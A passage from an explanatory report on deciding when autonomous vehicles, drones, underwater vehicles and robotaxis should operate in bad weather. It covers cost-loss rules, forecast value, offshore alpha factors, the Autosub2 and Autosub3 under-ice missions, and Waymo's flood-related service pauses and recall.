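C < g (q_b − q_g) L

With the same costs and failure chances as before, and a 20% chance of good weather each day, the operator waits five days on average. Waiting costs $10,000 and saves $19,000, so the operator should wait. If the chance is only 10%, the average wait costs $20,000, and the operator should go today, in the bad weather. The break-even point is again 10.5% ($2,000 divided by $19,000), but here it is the daily chance of good weather.

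Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. Each day the decision-maker either accepts the present terms, which ends the problem, or pays to see the next day's. "Stopping" here means starting the mission. If V is the lowest expected cost on a bad day, then:

V = min( q_b L, C + g q_g L + (1 − g) V )

The first term in the brackets is the cost of going now. The second is the cost of waiting a day, then going if the weather is good and facing the same choice if it isn't. For g = 0.2, going now costs $20,000 and waiting costs $11,000. The number of days already spent waiting doesn't appear in the equation, so an operator who was right to wait on Monday is still right to wait on Thursday unless the costs or the outlook have changed.

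The outlook often changes, because bad weather comes in spells. On a coast where 90% of days are good, a stormy day might still have only a 10% chance of being followed by a good one. An operator who used 90% in the formula on a stormy day would wait, but the correct figure is 10%, which makes going the better choice. The cost of waiting can also rise as a deadline approaches. With g = 0.2, waiting another day is worth 0.2 × $19,000, or $3,800. If the first day of waiting costs $2,000 and the second costs $5,000, the operator should wait one day and then go whatever the weather.

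Days are rarely just good or bad. Suppose that each day's failure chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2%, and that the operator learns it in the morning. The best rule is to go on the first day when it is below a cut-off, q*. At the cut-off, one more day's wait costs exactly as much as it saves on average:

C = L × E[max(q* − q, 0)]

Here q is the next day's failure chance and E is the average over its possible values. For this even spread, q* = √(0.04 × C/L). If waiting costs $2,000 a day and a loss costs $1,000,000, the cut-off is about 0.9%, and the operator waits 1.2 days on average. If waiting cost only $500 a day, the cut-off would fall to about 0.45% and the average wait would rise to 3.5 days. Even then, the operator wouldn't wait for a day with almost no risk. Suitable days are rarer for a mission that can't turn back, because it needs a weather window long enough for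 the whole trip.

### When the chance of failure is itself uncertain

For a learned component, q_b is usually a rough guess. For a single trip, this uncertainty doesn't change the expected cost, which is proportional to q_b and so depends only on its mean. Suppose engineers think new software is equally likely to have a failure chance in heavy rain of 0.001, the same as in dry weather, or 0.039. The mean is 0.02, so the threshold for waiting is again 10.5%.

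The uncertainty makes testing valuable. On a 20% forecast, the operator waits and pays $2,000. If a test could show which kind of software the operator had, half the time it would be the good kind, and the operator could go with no extra risk. The test would save $1,000 per decision on average, or $100,000 over a hundred decisions. If engineers already knew that q_b was exactly 0.02, the same test would be worth nothing, because no result could change the decision.

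Ordinary service is a slow way to get this information. One successful trip in heavy rain lowers the chance that the software is the bad kind from 50% to only 49%, and a hundred lower it to 2%. An operator can make those trips on a closed track or with a safety driver on board, so that a failure costs much less than $1,000,000.

The uncertainty also matters when many vehicles share the software. In bad conditions, a fleet of 200 cars would have four failures on average whether q_b is known to be 0.02 or is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.039. But the chance of more than ten failures is about 0.25% in the first case and 8% in the second. Now suppose that more than ten failures in one storm would shut down the company, at an additional cost of $1 billion, and that the chance of bad conditions is 5%:

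| Expected extra cost for the fleet | q_b known to be 0.02 | q_b either 0.001 or 0.039 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual failures, if the cars go | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| Loss of the company, if the cars go | about $130,000 | about $4,000,000 |
| Waiting | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The company should send out the fleet if it knows q_b and keep it in if it doesn't, even though the mean is the same in both cases. It could also send out only a few cars to limit the number of failures, since ten cars can't have more than ten failures.

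Even the larger of these totals leaves out the risk of ruin. Expected cost treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion as equal to a certain loss of $10 million, though a company might survive only the second. A course page from the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warns that a small chance of catastrophe may fall below the cost-loss threshold, so a client who follows the rule could still be ruined.

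### Missed storms and false alarms

Many forecasts reach the dispatcher as a plain warning or no warning, with no probability attached. Two numbers describe how good such warnings are. The hit rate, H, is the share of bad days that had a warning. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of good days that had one. If s is the share of days that are bad, an operator who waits on every warning pays on average, per day:

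C × [H s + F (1 − s)] + (q_b − q_g) L × (1 − H) s

The first part is the cost of waiting after a warning, whether the warning was right or wrong. The second is the extra loss on bad days without a warning. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses the same calculation, divided by the loss, to judge whether ice predictions are worth acting on.

Suppose that 10% of days are bad, and that the forecaster warns of 80% of those and gives false alarms on 10% of good days. For the operator with a $2,000 waiting cost and a $1,000,000 loss, the average daily costs, leaving out the good-weather risk that every policy shares, are:

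| Chance of failure in bad conditions | Always go | Always wait | Follow the warnings | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $400 | $2,000 | $420 | $200 |
| 0.02 | $1,900 | $2,000 | $720 | $200 |
| 0.05 | $4,900 | $2,000 | $1,320 | $200 |

In the middle row, following the warnings saves 69% as much as a perfect forecast would, compared with the better of the two fixed policies. In the top row, the operator does slightly better by ignoring the warnings, because waiting after every warning costs an average of $340 a day and prevents only $320 of expected losses. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, states that a forecast is most valuable to a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the share of bad days. For that user, the forecast's value is H − F, which is 70% in this example.

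A probability forecast suits more operators because each can choose its own threshold. The operator in the top row would wait only when the chance of bad weather exceeded 50%. Forecasters get these probabilities by running a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, a set of runs called an ensemble, and counting how often the bad weather appears. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, found its ensemble more valuable than its single high-resolution forecast at every cost-loss ratio.

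The probabilities have to be accurate, though. If storms follow 15% of the forecasts that give a 5% chance, an operator with a threshold of 10.5% will go on days when it should wait. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) argues that a higher overall accuracy score doesn't guarantee better decisions either. For example, a model that is better at telling 20 degrees from 25 doesn't help someone worried about frost. The researchers looked for real weather decisions with costs already written out as formulas, found none, and made up plausible ones. Operators of autonomous systems may likewise have to estimate C and L themselves before they can use any of these rules.

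An operator who follows the cost-loss rule correctly will see many false alarms. With a threshold of 10.5%, a wait on an 11% forecast is unnecessary 89% of the time. People lose patience with repeated false alarms, and *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes a penalty for the resulting loss of trust. A manager who counts unnecessary waits against a dispatcher is likely to make the problem worse.

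### Fixed limits and the temptation to press on

An operator can repeat the calculation for every trip or set a limit in advance, such as no departures when the chance of heavy rain is above 10%. A dispatcher who judges each case can consider details that the limit leaves out, such as an empty road or an urgent cargo. But the dispatcher also has customers waiting, and people under that pressure often decide badly.

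The best evidence comes from pilots of small aircraft. A pilot flying by sight has to stay clear of cloud, where it is easy to lose track of which way is up. An FAA study compared accidents in which such pilots flew into cloud or poor visibility with other accidents in private and light commercial flying. In the cloud and poor-visibility accidents, the odds of a decision error were about twice as high, and the odds of a perceptual error about three times as high. Injuries were much more severe (80.3% compared with 18.8% on the study's measure). The odds of a rule violation were 30 times as high, but that figure partly reflects how the groups were defined, since flying into cloud under visual rules is usually itself a violation.

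These pilots often had enough information to avoid the weather. In the accidents covered by the *Safety Spotlight* from AOPA, the US association of private pilots, investigators repeatedly cited poor decisions. The pilots either could have known about the conditions beforehand or should have noticed them getting worse. AOPA says the pilots in a fatal accident in Arkansas had discussed their concerns and agreed on ways to retreat if the weather got worse, but did not carry them out.

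Accident records overrepresent bad decisions, because pilots who turn back in time don't crash. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) therefore grouped 491 accident and incident reports by how the pilots behaved rather than how the flights ended. It also noted that weather was still one of the most serious safety concerns in this kind of flying after more than 50 years of research into the causes. That is a reason to doubt that better training in judgement would be enough.

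Dispatchers of driverless vehicles, by contrast, decide from the ground, with time to think, and don't risk their own lives. None of these studies measured how often dispatchers press on. But they get misleading feedback. In the example with q_b at 0.02, starting a trip on a 20% forecast raises the expected cost by $1,800 compared with waiting, yet 99.5% of such trips succeed.

One remedy is to set a limit and let the dispatcher cancel trips within it but not approve trips beyond it. This will prevent some trips that would have been worth making. The operator can reduce the number of these lost trips by recalculating the limit when it has new failure data or new software, at a time when nobody is waiting for a vehicle to leave.

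### If the passengers go with human drivers

When a robotaxi company stops service in the rain, some of its passengers will drive or call a taxi with a human driver instead. People also crash more in the rain, so the pause could increase the total number of crashes.

Stevens, Schreck and colleagues (2019), in *Precipitation and Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes*, measured how rain and snow change human drivers' risk of a fatal crash. They used weather radar to check whether rain or snow was falling at the place and time of 125,012 fatal crashes in the United States from 2006 to 2011, excluding those in which police had noted alcohol or other drugs. It was falling in 7.7% of the crashes, but only 5.8% of the time at the same places, hours and seasons. After adjustment, precipitation raised the risk by 34%. The risk was about 1.3 times the dry-weather risk in light precipitation and 2.46 times in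 heavy precipitation. These figures compare risk over time, not per mile, so if people drive less in the rain, the increase per mile is larger.

*Precipitation Effects on Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2016), an Iowa study of more than 600,000 crashes of all severities, found that crash risk was 1.69 times as high during precipitation as without it. The ratio was as low as 1.1 for rain and as high as 3.7 for snow and other frozen precipitation.

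Robotaxis start with an advantage. Teoh and colleagues' rates, 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, differ by a factor of 3.2. If every passenger switched to a human driver, a pause would reduce crashes only if rain raised the robotaxis' crash rate by more than 3.2 times as much as it raised the human one:

| Condition | Increase for human drivers | Increase for robotaxis at which both are equally safe |
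|---|---|---|
| Rain, lowest Iowa figure | 1.1 times | 3.5 times |
| All precipitation, Iowa | 1.69 times | 5.4 times |
| Heavy precipitation, US fatal crashes | 2.46 times | 7.8 times |
| Frozen precipitation, highest Iowa figure | 3.7 times | 11.7 times |

The third row is the least reliable, because it applies a figure for fatal crashes to crashes of every severity. All four rows use overall crash rates as dry-weather rates, which is nearly right because most driving is in dry weather.

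No published study reports how much robotaxis' crash rate rises on wet roads. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes, two of them on wet roads. If 5% of Waymo's 50 million miles were on wet roads, its wet-road rate was 0.8 crashes per million miles, which is lower than its overall rate. If only 0.5% were, the rate was 8 per million, well above the human average.

Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, and a pause removes those too. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. If a robotaxi drives one empty mile for each mile with a passenger, carrying people a million miles involves 2.56 crashes, and the human rate is only 1.6 times as high. If half of the passengers stay at home or take a train during a pause, and the rest drive their own cars, the pause reduces crashes by about a fifth, even when rain affects robotaxis and human drivers equally. The pause helps less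 if some passengers call human-driven taxis, which also drive empty miles.

Counting injuries instead of crashes strengthens the case for keeping robotaxis running. Waymo (2026) reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 220 million miles, which means human drivers had about 5.6 times as many. An empty car also has no occupants to injure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a larger difference in insurance claims, with Waymo having 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population over 25.3 million miles. Neither comparison gives a separate figure for bad weather.

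The time of day matters too. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same places at the same hours and found that the cars had 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles. More than half of that difference came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were 2 to 6 times the average, which Waymo attributes partly to fatigue and impaired driving. The study did not adjust for weather. Stevens and colleagues found almost no increase in fatal risk from precipitation overnight, but their data excluded crashes in which police noted alcohol or drugs.

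The objection is therefore strongest for light rain late on a Saturday night, in a city where most passengers would otherwise go by car and the fleet has a measured record on wet roads. Stopping service there could well cause more injuries than it prevents. In flooding, or any other condition the software may be unable to handle, the robotaxis' crash rate could rise by far more than the table allows for, and many cars could fail at once. A flooded street is also dangerous for human drivers, so passengers may be safest postponing the trip. The objection hardly applies to most drones, underwater vehicles and spacecraft, because nobody sends a person out in the same weather to do the job instead.

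A bad enough failure can also put far more passengers into human-driven cars than a pause does. A crash in a storm that closes a robotaxi service for a year takes away as many days of service as 365 one-day pauses. Counting only lost days of service, a one-day pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a closure by more than about 0.3 percentage points.

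## Missions that cannot be stopped once begun

A drone's operator can often call it back when the wind rises, but operators cannot call back an underwater vehicle that is 50 kilometres inside a cavity under the Antarctic ice. For a mission like that, conditions have to be acceptable from the start until the vehicle is safe again.

The point of no return is the place beyond which a vehicle can't get back to its starting point. For a battery-powered drone, it depends on the wind. If the battery lasts for a time E, and the drone's speed over the ground is u on the way out and h on the way home, the point lies at a distance:

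D = E × u × h / (u + h)

In still air, a drone with 30 minutes of power and an airspeed of 15 metres per second can fly out for 15 minutes, or 13.5 kilometres, and still return. If it has a tailwind of 5 metres per second on the way out and the same wind against it on the way back, it can fly out for 10 minutes, or 12 kilometres. Beyond that point it needs somewhere else to land, and the operator needs to know the weather there as well.

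Long missions need long spells of good weather, which are much rarer than good days. On a hypothetical coast, 60% of days are calm, and a calm day has an 80% chance of being followed by another. A one-day mission started on a random day has a 60% chance of calm weather throughout. The chance falls to 0.6 × 0.8², or 38%, for a three-day mission and to 25% for a five-day mission. Even if the operator waits for a calm day to start the five-day mission, the chance that the next four days will also be calm is only 41%.

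A poor route can also leave a vehicle unable to escape danger. Severe weather drove the Autonaut vehicle "Gordon" aground, but an inquiry report from Britain's National Oceanography Centre named planning error as the most influential root cause. The planners had put the last waypoint about half a mile from a lee shore (one the wind blows towards), so the vehicle had little room to drift.

### Planned time, contingency and the alpha factor

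Offshore engineers face this problem whenever a crane ship lowers a heavy structure that it can't leave hanging. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, sets out a method in its standard for marine operations, DNV-ST-N001. The engineers first work out the reference period, the time for which the weather has to hold. Kaasen and Ludvigsen (2022), in *Interrupt Criteria for DP-operated Devices*, a study of vessels that hold their position with thrusters, give it as:

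T_R = T_POP + T_C

The operation needs acceptable weather for its planned period (T_POP) plus the longest delay the engineers expect (T_C). A 30-hour tow with 15 hours of contingency therefore needs 45 hours of acceptable weather.

The planned period depends on whether the crew can stop the operation partway through. According to *Alpha Factors Explained*, a software company's help page on the standard, if the crew can't stop, the period runs from when the forecast is issued until the work ends. If they can, it is the time between two forecasts plus the time needed to stop safely. A 30-hour tow that can't be stopped and starts three hours after the forecast has a planned period of 33 hours. A ten-day survey has a planned period of only 14 hours if a new forecast arrives every 12 hours and the crew can recover the vehicle in two.

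Engineers may plan an operation around a weather forecast only if its planned period is under 72 hours, in which case it is called weather-restricted. For longer operations, they have to design for the worst seas the vessel is likely to meet, which they estimate with extreme-value statistics. An autonomous ship that takes three weeks to cross an ocean can't rely on a forecast for the whole crossing, so it has to be strong enough for the storms on the way.

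Forecasts are also wrong by varying amounts. A web guide to the standard, itself titled *DNV-ST-N001*, gives the rule that allows for this:

forecast limit = α × operational limit

The operational limit is the sea state the operation can safely handle, and α, the alpha factor, is a number below one. If the limit is a significant wave height of 2.0 metres and α is 0.75, the operation may start only if the forecast is no higher than 1.5 metres. Better forecasting and wave measurements on site raise α, while longer operations lower it. *Alpha Factors Explained* reproduces one set of values:

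| Time since the forecast | Limit of 2 m | Limit of 3 m | Limit of 4 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 hours | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Up to 24 hours | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Up to 36 hours | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The factor can change during a single operation. With a limit of 2 metres, the highest permitted forecast is 1.90 metres for the tenth hour and 1.80 for the thirtieth, so a forecast of 1.85 metres is acceptable for the tenth hour but not for the thirtieth. The factors are closer to one for higher limits, probably because an error of 20 centimetres is a smaller share of a large wave. All these factors are less cautious than 0.75, and Kaasen and Ludvigsen use 0.8 in their example, so an engineer has to choose values that suit the available forecasts.

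Suppose forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15% of the forecast. At a forecast of 1.5 metres, which is 0.75 of the 2.0-metre limit, the standard deviation is 0.225 metres and the waves exceed the limit about 1.3% of the time. If the standard deviation is 30% of the forecast, they exceed it about 13% of the time. A factor of 0.75 can therefore give good protection with one forecasting service but poor protection with a less accurate one.

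Setting an operational limit also means choosing how much risk to accept. In *Operational Criteria for DP-operated Vessels*, a report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Gutsch, Ludvigsen and Solaas (2026) simulated a drilling rig and a floating accommodation vessel with a gangway to a production ship. Engineers sometimes compare a limit with the "most probable maximum", the most likely value of the largest movement in a given sea. Under the usual statistical model, the largest movement has only a 37% chance, or exp(−1), of staying below this value, so an operation planned this way would exceed its limit 63% of the time in the roughest sea the plan allowed. The report recommends first choosing an acceptable chance of success, such as 90%, and deriving the wave limit from that. For the rig, using a high percentile of movement instead of the median lowered the wave height limit by about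 1 to 2 metres.

The rig's chance of success declined gradually as the waves grew, so a forecast error of half a metre made little difference. When the waves came from certain directions, the accommodation vessel's chance fell steeply, and the same error could change the outcome. Gutsch and colleagues consider a single alpha factor inadequate for such cases and recommend forecasts that show wave directions.

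### Tidal windows

Planners do not need to apply an alpha factor to the timing of tides. High waters come about 12.4 hours apart on most coasts. Spring tides, which have the largest range, come about every 14.8 days, and neap tides, which have the smallest, fall between them. Planners can therefore schedule a sandbar crossing months ahead for a vessel that needs extra depth.

If the tide rises to a height A above the mean level and the vessel needs a height h above it, the water is deep enough for:

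window = (12.4 / π) × arccos(h / A) hours

Consider a sandbar with an average of 5 metres of water over it, where A is 2.5 metres at springs and 1.2 at neaps. If A changes smoothly between the two, the choices are:

| Depth the vessel needs | Window at springs | Window at neaps | Usable days in every 14.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 m | 4.6 hours | 2.3 hours | All |
| 6.5 m | 3.7 hours | None | About 10 |
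| 7.4 m | 1.1 hours | None | About 2.6 |

Missing a high tide delays the vessel with the shallowest draught by about half a day. A three-day storm during spring tides can delay the one with the deepest draught by almost a fortnight, because the storm can cover all of that vessel's usable tides and the next ones come some 12 days later. An operator may therefore be right to accept worse weather on the last usable tide than on the one before.

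Surge doesn't follow the tide timetable, and it can be negative when offshore wind or high air pressure lowers the water. Pressure 30 hectopascals above average lowers the sea by about 0.3 metres. That would shorten the first vessel's spring window from 4.6 hours to 4.0 and close the third vessel's window completely. So h should include a margin for surge, which depends on a weather forecast.

Each further requirement leaves fewer suitable dates. The Allied landing in Normandy in June 1944 needed a low but rising tide soon after dawn, so that crews could see the obstacles on the beaches and landing craft could float off again. The airborne troops wanted moonlight the night before. That left 5, 6 and 7 June. General Eisenhower postponed the landing from the 5th because of bad weather, then went ahead on the 6th when his forecasters predicted a short improvement. Spring tides come at both full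 and new moon, so suitable tides would have returned about two weeks later, but without the moonlight. A severe storm struck the Channel on 19 June, during that later period.

Three suitable dates in a row are also less likely to include a calm day than three dates with independent weather. On the invented coast with 60% calm days, at least one of three days would be calm 94% of the time if each day's weather were independent. But a stormy day there has a 70% chance of being followed by another, which reduces the figure to 80%. Planners who treat the days as independent will underestimate the risk of losing the whole window.

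### The loss of Autosub2

For a vehicle under an ice shelf, the floating edge of an ice sheet, surface weather matters less than the ice overhead. In 2005, the British autonomous underwater vehicle Autosub2 disappeared beneath the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica on its second mission there. The ice above it was about 200 metres thick, according to *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'* (Fazackerley, 2005). The National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub* reports that a beacon gave the team the vehicle's exact position, but they had no way to retrieve it.

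Investigators couldn't identify the cause of Autosub2's loss without the wreck. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. Aborting is a sensible fallback in open water, where the vehicle surfaces and a ship collects it, but under an ice shelf it leaves the vehicle pressed against the ice.

The inquiry estimated a 52% chance that the fault originated in manufacture or assembly, 25% in maintenance, 14% in design, 7% in operations and 1% in external factors. The ice was therefore very unlikely to have caused the fault, but it made recovery impossible. The inquiry also criticised the team for having no formal procedure for assessing technical risk, which it called "a major management weakness".

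### Expert judgement and survival curves

The replacement, Autosub3, was due to go under the Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica, but its operators had too few under-ice missions to calculate a failure rate. An early risk assessment relied on estimates that the engineer Gwyn Griffiths made alone and then refined with the technical team. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007) acknowledged that this was open to criticism and set out to question outside experts more formally. *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) later described the resulting process as relying on expert judgement as much as on statistics.

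Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, explain how it worked. Autosub3's log listed 67 faults from about 2,180 kilometres of travel, all in open water. For each fault, experts estimated the probability that it would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Outside experts judged 63 of the faults, and the centre's own engineers judged the rest. Averaging each outside expert's answers over the 63 faults gives:

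| Environment | Lowest expert average | Mean of the eight averages | Highest expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.2% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| Coastal water | 0.3% | 2.7% | 9.8% |
| Sea ice | 1.7% | 11% | 28% |
| Ice shelf | 7.1% | 26% | 39% |

The same set of faults was about 12 times as likely to end in a loss under an ice shelf as in open water. For one fault, the centre's engineers estimated the chance of loss at 0.1% in open water and 67% under a shelf. These figures describe the chance of loss once a fault has occurred, not the chance of loss per mission.

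The experts disagreed so much that Brito and Griffiths built two risk models for each environment, one from the optimists' answers and one from the pessimists'. A single average would have hidden the disagreement from whoever had to approve the mission.

They then turned the estimates into a survival curve, which shows the chance that the vehicle is still safe after travelling a distance r:

S(r) = Π (1 − P(eᵢ) / nᵢ), for every fault i at a distance up to r

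P(eᵢ) is the experts' probability that fault i leads to a loss, nᵢ is the number of recorded cases that had reached the distance at which the fault appeared, and Π means the product of the terms. Suppose a fault with a 40% chance of loss appears at 5 kilometres, when ten missions are still under way, and one with a 50% chance appears at 20 kilometres, when five are. The chance of surviving beyond 20 kilometres is (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.10), or 86%. The usual version of this formula, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts each case as either a loss or a survival. By using the experts' probabilities instead, the team can learn from faults that could have destroyed Autosub3 but didn't.

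The optimists' survival curve for an ice shelf fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 kilometres and by only two over the next 70. This suggested that the crew could watch the vehicle for the first 30 kilometres in water where they could recover it, so that many faults would appear before it went under the ice. A vehicle that passed this test would have about a 98% chance (0.88/0.90) of surviving the next 70 kilometres.

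### The Autosub3 campaign

The centre's director set the highest acceptable chance of losing Autosub3 for four sets of missions. The minimum set had three missions with 60 kilometres each under the glacier's ice shelf, and the desirable set added three with 120 each. Both also had a version in case fast ice, which is sea ice attached to the coast, lay in front of the glacier. The first estimates from the survival curves were far above the director's limits:

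| Missions | Accepted chance of loss | Estimate, optimists to pessimists | Monitored distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no fast ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum, fast ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Desirable, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Desirable, fast ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The last column gives the monitored distance that brought the risk within the limit after engineers had also redesigned a faulty actuator. The calculation left out every fault from the mission on which that actuator had failed and assumed that Autosub3 would complete ten short missions without a fault. Some of the improvement therefore depended on predictions about repairs and future trials. Brito and Dawson (2020) later noted that research had not examined how reliably experts judge whether a repair will work.

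The ship found no sea ice at the glacier in January 2009, and Autosub3 completed its first three missions under the shelf. On the fourth, its collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice 55 kilometres in, but it reached open water with a damaged nose. It had found a ridge about 300 metres high on a seabed the planners had assumed was fairly flat, and the scientists asked for two more missions to study it.

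The centre's own experts judged that a collision like that had a 58% chance of destroying the vehicle. Brito and Griffiths added the collision to the record and recalculated the risk as about 5% for each new mission and 9% for the two combined. The director approved both missions, and Autosub3 returned safely from each.

The 9% for both missions may have been too low. The updated survival curve is S(r) = exp(−(r/3055)^0.5716), with r in kilometres, and Brito and Griffiths describe each mission as 100 kilometres under the ice with 48 kilometres of monitoring. The curve gives 5% per mission only if the 100 kilometres include the monitored 48. If the 100 kilometres come after the monitored 48, it gives 8% per mission and about 15% for both. Autosub3 actually travelled at least 110 kilometres under the ice each time, so the higher figure is probably closer. The director should have had the right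 number, though it might not have changed the decision, because the ridge had made the missions more valuable.

The campaign's success can't settle whether the estimates were accurate, because six missions under the shelf without a loss are compatible with a true chance of loss of up to 39% per mission. The method's main benefits were practical: it showed the team where the early faults were concentrated, and it let the director compare the danger of another mission with an agreed limit a few days after a frightening collision. Such vehicles still disappear, and The Maritime Executive's *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf* reports the loss of one, the research vehicle Ran, on its second expedition to Thwaites Glacier.

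The experts had also judged the risk in only one typical kind of sea ice, up to 2 metres thick and covering half the surface, with a capable icebreaker nearby. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* uses a Bayesian network to adjust their estimates for other ice and other ships. In one example, ice about 2 metres thick covered the whole surface and the ship could barely move. The upper end of the estimated chance of loss after a fault rose from 3–10% to 20–30%, close to the experts' estimates for an ice shelf. The risk to an underwater vehicle therefore depends partly on whether its support ship can reach it. The researchers checked that the network gave sensible results, for example that thicker ice never lowered the estimated risk, but did not test it against actual losses.

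### When the limit itself is uncertain

The alpha factor corrects for errors in the forecast but not in the operational limit. For a learned component, such as a vision system that guides a boat into its recovery cradle, the limit may be less certain than the forecast. Suppose engineers estimate that the system works in waves up to 2.0 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. With a forecast of 1.5 metres and the same 15% forecast error as before, the chance that the waves exceed the true limit is 18%, compared with 1.3% if the limit were exactly 2.0 metres. A perfect forecast would reduce the chance only to 16%. To get back to 1.3%, the operator would have to wait for a forecast of about 0.85 metres, which means an alpha factor of about 0.43.

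Forecasts are too low on some days and too high on others, but an error in the limit stays the same until someone discovers it or changes the software. If the true limit is 1.3 metres, the boat exceeds it every time it goes out in 1.5-metre waves. And if the vision system does worse in some mild conditions than in rougher ones, as some driving software did in simulated rain, no single wave height separates safe conditions from unsafe ones.

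Testing in realistic waves is the way to reduce this uncertainty, and expert judgement can help while tests are few. However, the Autosub experts worked from a fault log recorded in open water. They could adjust the consequences of each fault for the ice, but they had no record of faults that only the ice would cause. The failure of collision avoidance under the glacier, 55 kilometres in, may have been one of these. Monitoring the vehicle in open water can expose a loose connector or a leaking seal, but it cannot reveal such faults either. This weakness matters more for learned components. A vision system trained on open water, for example, may work perfectly for all 48 monitored kilometres and then fail when it first encounters ice.

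## How robotaxi operators pause service for storms and floods

A robotaxi operator can end a trip at almost any time by telling the car to park, whereas the team running Autosub3 could not stop a mission under the ice. The operator mainly has to decide when to pause service, because pausing too early denies people rides they could have taken safely, while waiting too long leaves cars standing in water. Waymo is the best documented example. Between December 2025 and December 2026 it paused service for bad weather in at least eight American cities, and a federal recall made part of its reasoning public.

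### Inputs and controls

Waymo says it watches forecasts, alerts and live weather conditions, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. A forecast can give several days' notice, but it covers a whole city or county and can't show which streets will flood. Alerts come from the National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, which issues a flash flood watch when conditions favour flash flooding and a warning when it is imminent or has begun. Live conditions, such as rainfall on radar, show where the danger is now, but that may be too late to protect the nearest cars.

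The operator's mildest control is to remove certain roads from the cars' map. It can also close roads only at certain times or in certain weather, send out fewer cars, or stop all rides. Waymo has used each of these. A full pause takes time because the cars are spread across the city and some have passengers. When Waymo paused service during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, it had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion (Waymo, *autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025).

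In 2019, when its commercial service was mainly in Phoenix, Waymo described a larger role for individual cars, which it said were designed to detect sudden extreme weather, such as a snowstorm, and stop safely until conditions improved. This approach suits weather that a car can recognise as it arrives. Floods are harder for a single car to handle, because water can run downhill into a street where little rain is falling, and a car that stops to wait may be in a place where the water is still rising.

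### Christmas Day 2025

Waymo paused its San Francisco Bay Area service on 25 December 2025 because of a National Weather Service flash flood warning early that morning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Waymo cited the warning in its app. A spokesperson confirmed to Guessing Headlights, for *Another Week, Another Pause*, that service resumed the same day. A flash flood watch was still in effect until 10 p.m. the next day, so Waymo was evidently willing to operate under a watch but not under that warning.

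An official alert is useful as a trigger because it comes at a definite time, from people who don't lose money when the cars stop. That leaves less to argue about for a dispatcher under pressure to keep the service running. But the NWS sets its thresholds for the general public, and a driverless car may get into trouble in shallower water than a flash flood warning implies. Flooding can also start before the alert, as it did in Atlanta five months later.

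### San Antonio and recall 26E026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The water swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

Waymo reported the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The company wrote that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a potentially impassable flooded lane. The fault was therefore in how the cars responded after detecting the hazard.

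Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, since it reduces the risk of losing grip on a film of water. It doesn't help in deep water, where a car floats if the water is deeper than:

floating depth = c + m / (ρA)

Here c is the height of the car's underside above the road, m is the car's mass, A is the area of the underside, and ρ is the density of water, 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre. The formula treats the car as a watertight box, so it gives only a rough figure. A 2,000-kilogram car whose 8-square-metre underside is 0.15 metres above the road would float in about 0.40 metres of water. At a depth of 0.30 metres, the water supports 60% of the car's weight, which leaves the tyres with 40% of their normal grip to resist a current.

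The car can apply this physical limit only if it can determine the water's depth, and muddy water hides the road. Its software has to estimate the probability that the water is impassable and apply the cost-loss rule, as a dispatcher would. With invented costs of $200 for a stop on a quiet road and $50,000 for a flooded car, the car should stop if that probability exceeds 0.4%, which means stopping for almost any water whose depth it can't determine. If the stopped car would block a lane that ambulances need, raising the cost of the stop to, say, $5,000, the threshold rises to 10%. A car that always stops at water will avoid the San Antonio failure but may block ambulances on a busy street.

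Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 24 April. It covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. The interim remedy narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD), restricting where and when they could drive, and left their response to water to be fixed later. Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Because the restrictions required no new parts, the company could apply them to the whole fleet on the day of the accident.

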